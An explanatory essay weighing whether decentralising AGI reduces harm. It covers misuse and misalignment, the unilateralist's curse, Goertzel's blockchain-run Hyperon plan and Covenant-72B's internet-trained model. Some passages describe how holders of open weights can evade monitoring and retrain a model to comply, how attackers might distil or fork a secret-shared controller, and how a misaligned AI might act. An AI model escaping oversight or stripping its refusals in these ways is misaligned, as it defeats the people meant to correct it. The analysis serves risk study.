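# Mitigating AGI Risk: Would Decentralised AGI Reduce Harm?

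## What decentralised AGI means and which harms it might reduce

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that can do practically any mental task people can do. AGI is decentralised when many parties share its training, ownership, operation or weights (the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model) and no single party has control. Supporters argue that if no company, state or machine holds AGI alone, none can use it to rule over everyone else. Opponents argue that decentralisation gives more people access to a dangerous technology and may leave nobody able to switch it off.

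Both sides can accept that AGI could bring large gains in science, health and wealth if people manage its risks. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) make a version of this claim for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. They expect AGI to help with drug discovery, medical diagnosis, economic growth and climate change, and say developers must take even a small possibility of harm seriously and prevent it.

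Some of the gains have arrived. By late 2026, AI systems write software, prove mathematical theorems and predict the shapes of proteins. Progress in medicine has been slower. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026. A decision on the closest candidate, zasocitinib, is expected in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Even if AI finds molecules faster, they still need human trials. The last phase alone takes one to four years, and at the tracker's success rates, about six in a hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Cures on a large scale and the general wealth that AGI's developers forecast have not yet arrived.

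How much people gain also depends on who has access. Dragan and colleagues hope that advanced tools will let a small organisation take on problems that only large, well-funded institutions could tackle before. But access can mean either receiving what AGI produces or running AGI oneself. A patient, for example, can take a cheap new drug without running the system that designed it. Much of the argument about decentralisation concerns whether people need to run AGI themselves or whether access to what it produces is enough.

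### How the idea began

The aim of spreading AI itself appears in the founding statement of OpenAI (2015), then a non-profit research company. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the statement on the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both include the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". In 2015, the company's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Altman expected a few bad actors among many AIs, just as there are some criminals among mostly decent people. *Should AI Be Open?*, an early critique on the Future of Life Institute's site, compared the plan to sending every household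 instructions for building a nuclear weapon. In a later mission statement, OpenAI promises to spread AGI's benefits widely but no longer mentions spreading AI itself.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if developers promptly released their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He concluded that openness would make it less likely that a small group captures the future, but would also make the race to build advanced AI closer. Suppose a control mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with close rivals cannot spend those months without losing its lead, and a large enough field will contain at least one team willing to skip the work. In the same year, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann argued for decentralised AGI in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*.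 They objected to building one AGI with the right goals, which they called a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. They argued that anyone able to constrain the first AGI well enough to give it good goals could also stop it from taking over, and could deploy many AGIs at once for owners with different ends. These would check one another as the branches of a constitutional government do. The proposal requires computer systems that even an AGI cannot break into. Peterson and colleagues believe that most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that few people adopt them because a multi-trillion-dollar software industry is already built on insecure foundations.

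### Four things that can be decentralised

Bostrom was writing about ideas and code, while Peterson and colleagues were writing about running systems with different owners. Four senses of decentralisation need separating, because a system can be decentralised in one sense and centralised in the others.

Training is the computation that produces the weights. A company normally does it in its own data centres, but independent participants can pool their machines over the internet, as they did for Covenant-72B. The difference matters to regulators because they can monitor or stop AI development at a large data centre. Decentralised training does not by itself determine who may use the model, since the participants could agree to sell it to one firm.

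Ownership covers who decides what a system is for and who profits from it. A listed company may have a million shareholders and still train and run its model under one management. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) proposes going further by giving voting power to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote and whose rules run as software on a blockchain. It contrasts this with Google in 2018, when 4,000 employees petitioned against the military use of their technology. Management gave up one contract, but the employees had no votes and management could still change its mind. The paper's examples of the alternative are SingularityNET and Algovera, which use blockchains to decide what AI work to fund. Algovera is the authors' own organisation and paid for the paper.

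The weights of an open-weight model are decentralised because anyone may download, run and modify them. Clifton and colleagues describe how EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, trained and released a language model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. One group chose the data and did the training, but after the release nobody could say how many people had copies.

Operation concerns who runs the system and whose machines it runs on. A smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain is a program that runs on many computers at once, and Peterson and colleagues point out that Ethereum would act improperly only if a supermajority of participants visibly broke the rules. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wants to run an AGI on a network of this general kind. Operation can also be decentralised only on the surface. Thousands of people may run agents (AI systems that take actions with tools over many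 steps) that all depend on one company's model over the internet, and that company can cut all of them off. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, take seriously the possibility that AGI will first appear as a group of cooperating agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. Such a group could have many operators but still depend on a single company's model.

Decentralisation is also easier to reverse in some of the four senses than in others. A company can buy back its shares, and members of a DAO can vote again, but nobody can recall model weights from every computer that has downloaded them.

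### Which harms, and in which direction

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts the ways AI might severely harm humanity by what drives them. It distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI is the adversary; mistakes, which have no adversary; and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The scheme comes from Google DeepMind and takes the developer's point of view, defining misuse as use that goes against the developer's intent. That definition would not cover a company that deliberately turned its own AGI on the public. Fear of that case motivates decentralisation, so misuse has to include harm that any holder causes on purpose. A holder is any person, company, state or group able to run a powerful AI system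 for its own ends. It also helps to split structural risks into harm from interaction among systems and concentration of power, because decentralisation affects the two in opposite ways.

Concentration of power means that a small group gains lasting control over others because it alone commands the strongest AI. Decentralising the weights or operation of AGI should reduce this harm, since other holders would have the means to resist. Bostrom agrees that it would tend to reduce concentration, but has reservations. Once everyone has the algorithms, computing power becomes the scarce input, so influence follows existing wealth and state power. If shared knowledge is one insight short of AGI, a small group might well find that insight, whereas under full secrecy large organisations would have much better odds. Clifton and colleagues concede that one person can control many blockchain accounts,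 so decentralised ownership gives weaker protection than it seems to. Having many holders also would not guarantee that wealth reaches most people. Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose most of their economic value once AGI is widespread, which would leave people without capital with nothing to trade. They propose giving every living person an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space.

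Misuse should increase when more people hold the weights or operate the system. The defences that Shah and colleagues propose include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and guarding the weights against theft. Most of these need a developer who stands between the user and the model. A user with the weights on a private computer can avoid the monitoring and retrain the model to comply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, add that successful alignment can increase the risk of misuse, because an AGI that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants a catastrophe. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise this risk. Altman's point that the defenders would have AGI too supports decentralisation, but its force depends on the offence–defence balance,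 that is, on whether a given increase in capability helps attackers or defenders more.

It is unclear whether decentralisation would reduce harm from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned AGI with a thousand equals can probably do less damage than one with none. Bostrom finds this only weakly reassuring, noting that the existence of many competing humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness also encourages developers to use the same code, so their AIs may all contain the same control flaw. Bostrom also doubts that a balance among powerful AIs would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them. In addition, a developer in a close race cannot easily accept a safety measure that slows its system down. Decentralisation may therefore limit the damage from one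 failure while making failures more frequent.

Accidents are harms that neither a person nor an AI intended. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to prevent most severe cases. Many small operators would probably have more accidents than one careful operator, because some would test badly, but each accident would affect fewer people. That advantage disappears if they all run the same model and it fails everywhere on the same input. Clifton and colleagues see a possible benefit in public, unalterable records of AI failures, which they compare to the shared accident data that helped make aviation safer.

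Decentralised operation should increase the harm from interactions among AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between agents with different goals, and from collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market. Aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users have opposed interests. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a group of agents can become unstable even when every model in it is aligned, and that past a certain point correcting individual agents no longer restores stability. A single company that runs a million agents faces some of the same problems, but it has the authority to stop them all.

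Experts think power centralisation, which decentralised AGI might reduce, is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, which it might make worse. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars. If governments and companies did nothing new, the average estimate was 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, these fell to 12% and 11%. Misalignment fell by about 8 points to 9%, and competitive dynamics, the race that Bostrom worried about, fell from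 16.6% to 7%. These are averages of personal judgement with wide margins of error (before countermeasures, roughly 15–28% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12–25% for power centralisation), and a loss of 100 billion dollars is a low bar for a catastrophe, but they still make it hard to dismiss the risks of either concentrating AGI or spreading it widely.

### One holder or a thousand

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two fears trade off. Suppose that a single holder of AGI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, through misuse or misalignment. Now suppose instead that 1,000 independent holders have AGI, and that having 999 rivals lowers each one's chance to 0.01%. If *p* is each holder's chance of causing a disaster and *n* is the number of holders, all of them avoid disaster with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about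 9.5%. That is nearly twice the risk with a single holder, even though each of the 1,000 is 500 times less likely to cause a disaster.

Defence can reverse the result. If defenders stop 70% of attempts, each holder's effective chance falls to 0.003% and the total chance to about 3%.

| Holders | Chance of disaster for each | Attempts that defenders stop | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
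| 1 | 5% | none | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | none | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 70% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 70% | 26% |

With 1,000 holders, defenders must stop about 49% of attempts to match the single holder's 5%. With 10,000, they must stop about 95%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of holders, which a developer can no longer control after releasing the weights. It also depends on the quality of defence, which probably differs from one field to another. Bostrom imagines that engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. In that field, the 70% figure would be far too optimistic.

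The remaining assumption is that the systems fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 holders run copies of one model, with an additional 2% chance that a hidden flaw makes every copy fail together, including those the defenders rely on. The 3% then rises to 4.9%, and almost all of the advantage over a single holder disappears. Different designs would help, but many holders of the same open-weight model would share one design.

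The calculation treats all disasters as equally bad, which they may not be. A sole holder's disaster could be a permanent dictatorship, while one holder among a thousand might cause something terrible from which the world recovers. Someone who thinks the dictatorship ten times worse could reasonably prefer the 9.5%. That reasoning would not reassure someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic, which a minor holder could also release.

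### The unilateralist's curse

The same formula applies when every holder means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take some step that affects everyone. They judge the step's value independently, with some random error. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that and hold back, but it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value and acts. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

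In the model, the true value of the step is *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and *V* is −1, so that the step is clearly bad, one person has about a 16% chance of judging it good. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50% with four people and about 58% with five, even though nobody in the model is malicious or biased.

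Releasing a model's weights is subject to the unilateralist's curse. If five laboratories have similar models and four decide that release is too dangerous, the fifth can still release its own. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when a step is irreversible, citing Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 in the belief that they could do little harm. The reverse problem arises when a plan needs everyone's participation, because a single refusal is enough to block it. A pause in AI development that required every capable developer's consent would have this weakness, which is one reason some people would prefer a single leading developer.

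Under all the proposed remedies, people give their own judgement less weight. They can share evidence before acting, require a higher estimated benefit the more people could act, or defer to a majority vote. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines at a conference the next year. But they belonged to a recognisable profession. Participants in a permissionless network, which is open to anyone who follows the protocol, may not know how many others there are, let alone be able to hold a binding vote.

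Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who would have been outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably acted against the judgement of most colleagues with the same access. Bostrom and colleagues reply that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting the deference, but that modern science, which rewards originality, may no longer have that deference to protect it from the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse afflicts agents who act on their first estimate without allowing for the chance that they are the most optimistic person in the group, and that it is often misread as afflicting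 any group of agents. These objections are strongest where a mistake can be reversed, so they are weakest for model weights that anyone can copy.

Decentralising an AGI's weights creates the unilateralist's curse, because every holder can act alone. If ownership is decentralised instead, a majority vote can lift the curse, because the owners make a single decision that follows the middle opinion rather than the most optimistic one. Clifton and colleagues favour such votes, but note that a DAO that discovered a plausible route to AGI would have to describe it to its members before they could vote on whether to proceed, and any member could leak it.

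## Goertzel's plan for an AGI run on a blockchain network

Ben Goertzel wants to run AGI on a blockchain network that no company or state controls. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he argues that this is the safest realistic way to build it. The essay replies to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wants developers to keep open the option of slowing down or pausing together. OpenAI wants to keep developing AI, with the United States in the lead and defensive uses growing faster than offensive ones. Goertzel thinks each company has chosen a single approach and ignored the conditions that determine its effect. He names seven conditions, which he calls hinges, and argues that his own system is likely to satisfy them.

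Goertzel has a stake in the answer because he heads both SingularityNET, which runs a blockchain marketplace for AI services, and the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, a group of blockchain projects that includes SingularityNET, according to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. He held a version of the view long before either existed. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, and looked for ways to make an open-source one more likely to be friendly.

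The plan would decentralise AGI's operation and ownership. The code would also be open, but no participant would hold a complete copy of the system's most capable part. By contrast, anyone can download a complete open-weight model.

### Hyperon and ASI Chain

Goertzel and his colleagues are building Hyperon, a software framework for AGI. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of weights that people cannot read directly. Hyperon gives several kinds of AI a shared knowledge store, the Atomspace. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes it as a metagraph, a web of nodes and links connected in complex ways. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), an earlier paper by Goertzel, many algorithms read and update the Atomspace and help one another through it. External neural networks, including large language models (LLMs), can also connect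 to it.

Hyperon's main methods are neural networks, logical inference and evolved programs. If Hyperon were used to study a disease, a neural network might extract from a research paper the statement that a drug affects a certain protein. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), Hyperon's inference engine, might combine this with other uncertain statements about the protein and the disease to estimate how likely the drug is to help. MOSES, which generates many small programs, tests them and keeps the best, might then evolve one that predicts which patients respond. Each method would write its results to the Atomspace for the others to use. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, also stores programs in the Atomspace, so a program can rewrite itself or other programs.

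Hyperon would run on a blockchain called ASI Chain. In a press release on DL News, the alliance says that existing blockchains suit token transfers and simple smart contracts but cannot coordinate reasoning by AI systems at scale. ASI Chain uses MeTTa for its smart contracts, so parts of the AGI's thinking could run as contracts that many computers execute and check. Other parts could run faster and more cheaply on ordinary machines outside the blockchain.

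Hyperon and ASI Chain are both unfinished. In November 2025, the ASI Alliance announced a first alpha version of Hyperon and a devnet, an early network for developers to experiment on. In early August 2026, Goertzel wrote in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that ASI Chain was still in devnet, with a test network and then the main network to follow. His team already uses agents called OmegaClaws, which combine an LLM with memory and reasoning in the Atomspace, but he describes an OmegaClaw as "not yet an AGI".

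### A lower target than shared values

Goertzel thinks people use the word "alignment" for two different goals. In the "warm" sense, an AI shares human goals and values. In the "cold" sense, which he calls acatastrophe, it never does anything horrible to humanity, whatever its other goals are. Acatastrophe rules out killing, enslaving or tormenting humanity, or ruining people's lives. It also rules out replacing humans by force with a superior successor, but it allows a transition that people choose for themselves over generations.

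An AI could have alien tastes and ultimate goals and still meet this standard. Conversely, most of the people who have caused mass destruction shared broad human values. Goertzel therefore objects to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give a superintelligence something like maternal instincts. He thinks it is harder to make a machine love people than to stop it from destroying them. His next goal is abundance, meaning enough water, food, energy, health care and education for everyone. That requires an AI disposed to help people, but it doesn't have to agree with them about everything.

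The lower target is less demanding about an AI's values but requires just as much reliability. Goertzel says that in a world with many AGIs, every one of them must always meet the target, and small risks of failure add up across many AGIs just as they do across many holders. An AI also needs to understand a good deal about human values to know what would ruin someone's life.

Goertzel accepts that, whatever the architecture, somebody must specify, achieve, verify, maintain and enforce the standard. He mentions that Hyperon has a goal system for preserving its goals as it modifies itself, but doesn't explain it in the essay. The seven conditions mostly concern who can see, copy, correct or resist an AGI. Even if his network satisfied all of them, its builders would still have to make the AGI harmless.

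### Hardware, transparency and speed

The chokepoint condition is whether the first AGI will need a giant computing facility that governments can find and monitor. Goertzel says Hyperon won't need one. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals back through the whole network. Hyperon works more naturally with methods such as predictive coding, in which each part learns mainly from errors close to it, so large numbers of ordinary computers could share the work. Its logic and evolved programs are even less demanding. If AGI can run this way, nobody can verify a pause by watching large data centres. The claim holds only if Hyperon or something like it reaches AGI on such hardware, and Covenant-72B, the model trained on pooled machines, is a long way from AGI.

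Goertzel concludes from the missing chokepoint that decentralisation is a fact, and that the only choice left is which decentralised system to build. But he expects the chokepoint to disappear "in the world this architecture brings about". If Hyperon removes the chokepoint, then building Hyperon is a choice, and anyone who values the option of a pause has a reason to oppose it. He could reply that someone else will get AGI to run on ordinary hardware anyway. That may be true, but he would need evidence that doesn't depend on his own project succeeding.

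Goertzel has a stronger case on observability, which means being able to tell what an AGI is doing, whether it is becoming dangerous and whether it has altered its own code. People can read a chain of PLN inferences, search the Atomspace and examine the programs that MOSES produces, whereas they mostly have to infer a neural network's goals from its behaviour. For this to make an AGI observable, the readable parts must do the important reasoning, and reviewers must be able to keep up with them. Ten million inferences that use concepts the system invented may not be easy to check. OmegaClaw doesn't yet meet the first requirement, because an LLM still does much of the work. Goertzel says that users of these agents are gradually moving control from the LLM to the Atomspace.

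This benefit comes from Hyperon's design and would not require decentralised operation. One company could run Hyperon in its own data centre and let outside inspectors read everything. Goertzel compares his network with an opaque corporate laboratory and with a free-for-all of black-box open-weight models, but not with a transparent Hyperon run by a single accountable operator.

Takeoff is the speed at which AI improves once it starts improving itself. Being first would bring commercial advantage and status in a gradual takeoff, and could bring control of the future in a sudden one. Goertzel doesn't predict which will happen, but he claims that Hyperon would make any takeoff safer because it improves in small steps that people can follow. For that to work, the effects of a change must be as easy to follow as the change itself. But in a later essay, Goertzel expects that ten patiently added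 components may suddenly start working together and produce a gain that no smaller set of them could. Reviewers might therefore understand every component and still be surprised by the result.

### Can a network resist copying?

The plan's safeguards would be of little use if a malicious group could copy the AGI and run it alone. Goertzel calls this problem forkability and considers it the crux. He agrees that ordinary open-weight models can be copied this way. On his network, he argues, a thief could copy the code but not the constantly updated model of the world, the marketplace of cooperating agents or the records of who is trustworthy, and he thinks the system's intelligence lies in this live network.

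This argument has some merit. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's articles and software, but a copy without the editors soon goes out of date. It still contains every article from the day it was made, which is enough for many purposes. Similarly, someone who wants to design one weapon doesn't need an AGI that stays up to date for years. The network can resist forking only if a part of it loses the dangerous abilities when someone separates it from the rest.

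Lead-scaling is the condition that the network keeps pulling ahead of any breakaway copy, or fork, as more people and machines join. Goertzel argues that more participants will give the network a richer model of the world and make it improve faster, so a fork will fall further behind. This requires the gains from participation to outweigh the difficulty of coordinating everyone. It also assumes that those who run the fork cannot keep up by copying whatever the network publishes, as programmers often do with forks of open-source software. A state or large company could also add far more compute to its fork than a typical participant has.

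In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a technical defence he calls cryptographic laterality. It protects the part of Hyperon that handles inference control, which means choosing the next step of reasoning from a vast number of possibilities. Hyperon would learn to do this by reasoning slowly, recording which steps helped and using the patterns it found to guide the next round. Patterns from biology, finance and other fields would combine into a general controller that works better than one trained in any single field. Because that controller would be a target for theft, the network would never store it in one place.

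The method relies on secret sharing. One way to share a secret number among several people is to draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person one point on the line. Nobody can work out the secret from a single point, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret. More complicated curves require more points. The method also uses secure multiparty computation, which lets the people holding the points calculate with the secret without reassembling it. In Goertzel's proposal, the machines on the network would jointly work out only the next action, such as requesting a premise, giving a source less weight or refusing a task, and no machine would ever hold the whole controller in readable form.

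If the controller is split among 100 machines and any 67 can operate it, a thief would have to corrupt 67 of them, but any 34 could stop it by not taking part. This would give a network without a central operator something close to an off switch for its most capable reasoning, although local reasoning would continue. However, 34 hostile machines could also block useful work.

Computing this way is slow, so Goertzel would reserve it for a small set of important decisions. Riskier tasks would need larger and more varied groups of machines. A task that draws on biology, chemistry and security might require trusted machines from each field, independent validators and a separate group with governing authority.

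He also states exactly what the defence has to achieve. Let Cap be the capability of the live network, and let Fork be the greatest capability that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time can extract or rebuild. Let θ be the level at which a detached system could help cause a catastrophe. The defence works if

Fork < θ < Cap.

A fork can be dangerous even when Cap is much larger than Fork. Suppose, with invented units, that the network has a capability of 100, a fork gets a tenth of that and θ is 8. The fork's capability is then 10, which is above θ, so it is dangerous. If the network grows to 1,000 and a fork still gets a tenth, the network's lead grows from 90 to 900, but the fork's capability rises from 10 to 100, making it far more dangerous. Lead-scaling therefore helps only if the stealable fraction shrinks quickly enough as the network grows.

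Goertzel lists several ways the defence could fail. An attacker could study the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation of the controller, a method known as distillation. He regards this as the main remaining attack and would counter it with narrow outputs, limits on queries and a controller that keeps changing. Someone could create enough fake identities to form an approved group. Careless logging could expose the full controller in a single file. The network would also lack full protection early on, before it has built up enough experience to protect. Even if nobody steals anything, an approved group could use the network to do harm.

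Secret sharing also weakens the case for observability, because nobody can read the controller that directs the AGI in Part 2, whereas anyone can inspect the AGI's thinking in Part 1. Goertzel adds an audit layer that records who approved each step and uses cryptographic proofs to disclose selected facts. These proofs might confirm that the machines followed the rules without explaining why the controller chose a particular line of reasoning.

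People are already copying the work that leads up to Hyperon's AGI, and Goertzel encourages them. At the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco in July 2026, he met many attendees who had told their agents to download research papers, including his, and turn them into an AGI. He calls parallel forks "a feature rather than a nuisance" because different groups can try different designs and exchange the best parts. That is a sensible way to do research, but someone who can build a good controller from published papers doesn't need to steal one. Cryptographic laterality is still a draft, and Goertzel says work on the mathematics has only just begun.

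### Who defends the network and who governs it

Goertzel compares his network to an immune system in which thousands of participants look for threats and quickly share fixes. This could work well where defenders can detect an attack, trace it and undo the damage, as they often can with a hacked computer. He concedes that it would not work well against engineered pathogens, because no fix can recall a virus after its release. In his example, an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the global network helps a small group to build a bioweapon while the group hides in a bunker. Defenders would have to stay ahead in every field to prevent this, because the group needs only a brief advantage in one.

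He replies that secrecy doesn't robustly protect against this either, because rivals can spy on a company and reverse-engineer its work. He allows two exceptions: a global surveillance regime, and a world in which AGI needs huge facilities and nobody ever finds a way to shrink it. The need for huge facilities is less far-fetched than he suggests, since the leading laboratories train their models in them. It is less certain whether others can shrink those models. Goertzel also concedes that a determined state could rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it, which weakens his answer on forkability for the holders with the most resources.

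Stewardship concerns whether those in charge want what is good for people and are competent to bring it about. Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state pursues its own dominance, while a network would pursue some blend of its participants' aims. Goertzel (2026) adds in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that competitive pressure can push any person, company or nation into harmful behaviour, so putting AGI into the right hands isn't enough. But the blend would serve humanity only if the participants were representative of it, and people without computers, tokens or technical skills would have little say. Goertzel also worries about who would pay a basic income in the Central African Republic once AGI takes over people's work, and it isn't obvious how his network would solve this.

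Participants would not necessarily have equal power either. Goertzel concedes that "whales", people or firms with very large holdings of tokens, can capture a system that gives votes in proportion to tokens. He wants ASI Chain to weight votes by reputation and to set constitutional limits on what a majority can do. The DL News interview describes further plans, including verification of AI before deployment, time locks that delay a decision before it takes effect, and delegated proof of stake, in which token holders choose who validates transactions. Time locks would give people a chance to object or leave, but delegated proof of stake still gives the most influence to those with the most tokens. Goertzel describes capture as a problem his team has not solved.

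### The record so far

Goertzel wrote in Part 1 that his team was not far from systems that would outperform the big companies' LLMs in important practical ways. None of his three essays on the plan includes test results to support this. In August 2026, he reported that his team had designed a set of tests for measuring progress towards general intelligence but did not yet have one. The design had strict rules against cheating and environments including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory. He also acknowledged that the planned cycle of self-improvement could stall.

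In September, the AGI Society, which Goertzel also heads, reviewed the evidence on OpenAI's neural model GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning between requests. If AGI first arrives as a model of this kind, it will come from large data centres, and Goertzel's answers on the chokepoint, observability and forkability will not apply to it. He could connect such a model to Hyperon, but the network would then depend either on a company that can cut off access or on an open-weight model that anyone can copy.

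Outside evidence about the alliance's technology mostly concerns Agentverse, a platform for agents run by its member Fetch.ai. Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha examined about 204 of its documented functions in early 2026 for *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) and found that the platform provided less than its documentation described. They called it an "early-stage agent cloud". *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026), an apparently machine-written article, reports that Dey and Viradecha found 62 missing capabilities, some of them in observability and security, and about 36,000 active agents, where Fetch.ai had advertised around three million. Agentverse is separate from Hyperon, so these findings don't show that Hyperon fails, but they are a reason to check the alliance's claims against measurements.

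The alliance has also had trouble governing itself. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that the three projects formed the alliance in March 2024 and agreed to adopt Fetch.ai's token, FET, as their common token. Each project's foundation kept its own governance. According to Yellow's *What caused the Fetch.ai Ocean Protocol dispute*, Goertzel became chief executive, Fetch.ai's founder, Humayun Sheikh, became chairman, and two leaders of Ocean Protocol held the other seats on the governing council. On 9 October 2025, Ocean withdrew its directors and left with immediate effect. By then, holders had converted about 81% of Ocean's tokens into FET.

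The two sides disagree about what went wrong. Hayes reports that Ocean said Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens belonging to an independent community treasury, and that the alliance was slow and cared more about show than products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed this. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping $120 million in Fetch.ai tokens* describes the accusation against Ocean. The analytics firm Bubblemaps traced 661 million Ocean tokens that Ocean appeared to have converted into about 286 million FET, most of which then went to the exchange Binance or to a private dealer. Sheikh called the transfers unauthorised and offered a $250,000 bounty for information. Ocean's exit suggests that a member can escape a leadership it distrusts, which is one thing a decentralised system should allow. But the handful of founders who ran the alliance could not agree on who controlled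 a treasury, and control of an AGI would give them much more to fight over.

A theft in September 2026 tested the alliance's security. According to Rekt (2026), an attacker got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure and obtained valid signatures for its bridge, the software that moves tokens between blockchains. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reports that the attacker took 8.7 million FET from Fetch.ai's bridge, created hundreds of millions of other tokens from nothing and made about $2.25 million. The attacker also emptied 16 wallets, at least four of which analysts had linked to staff of SingularityNET or its partner NuNet. White, in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, notes that the pattern suggests the attacker had significant access to all three organisations' systems.

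The attacker authorised the false tokens using a few keys held in ordinary company systems, and did not need to defeat the blockchains. After the theft, the blockchain analysts at Bitquery warned that most of the signing keys were still unchanged. Secret sharing would make such keys harder to steal, but only if separate organisations with separate security hold the pieces. If one intruder can enter three member organisations in a weekend, a group of 67 machines may offer much less protection than people would expect from its size.

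## Covenant-72B: a large model trained over the internet by independent participants

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion weights that independent participants trained together over the internet. In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described the training run as the largest collaborative one of its kind. The company Covenant AI organised the run, but anyone with suitable hardware could join without its approval. The run decentralised training, and the company then decentralised the weights by publishing them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

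Goertzel expects Hyperon to learn differently from today's neural networks, and AGI to avoid the chokepoint of the giant data centre as a result. Covenant-72B is an ordinary neural network trained without such a data centre, so it shows how much developers can already do without Hyperon.

### Why training usually needs a data centre

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. After each batch of text, the training software calculates the gradient, which contains one number for each weight, indicating how to change that weight to make the predictions slightly better. To speed up training, developers give each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups then have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies would become different models.

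One gradient for a model with 72 billion weights takes up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Sending it over a connection that uploads 110 megabits a second would take almost six hours. The calculation for one step of Covenant-72B took about 40 seconds, so the chips would have been idle nearly all the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years to train in the ordinary way over typical home connections.

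Data centres solve this with special cables that carry tens of gigabytes a second between machines and hundreds within a machine. Data centres also make failures manageable. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. In ordinary training, a single failed chip can stop all the others, but a company that owns the chips can swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy of the model. Volunteers on the internet switch their machines off without warning, and nobody has spare machines ready to replace them.

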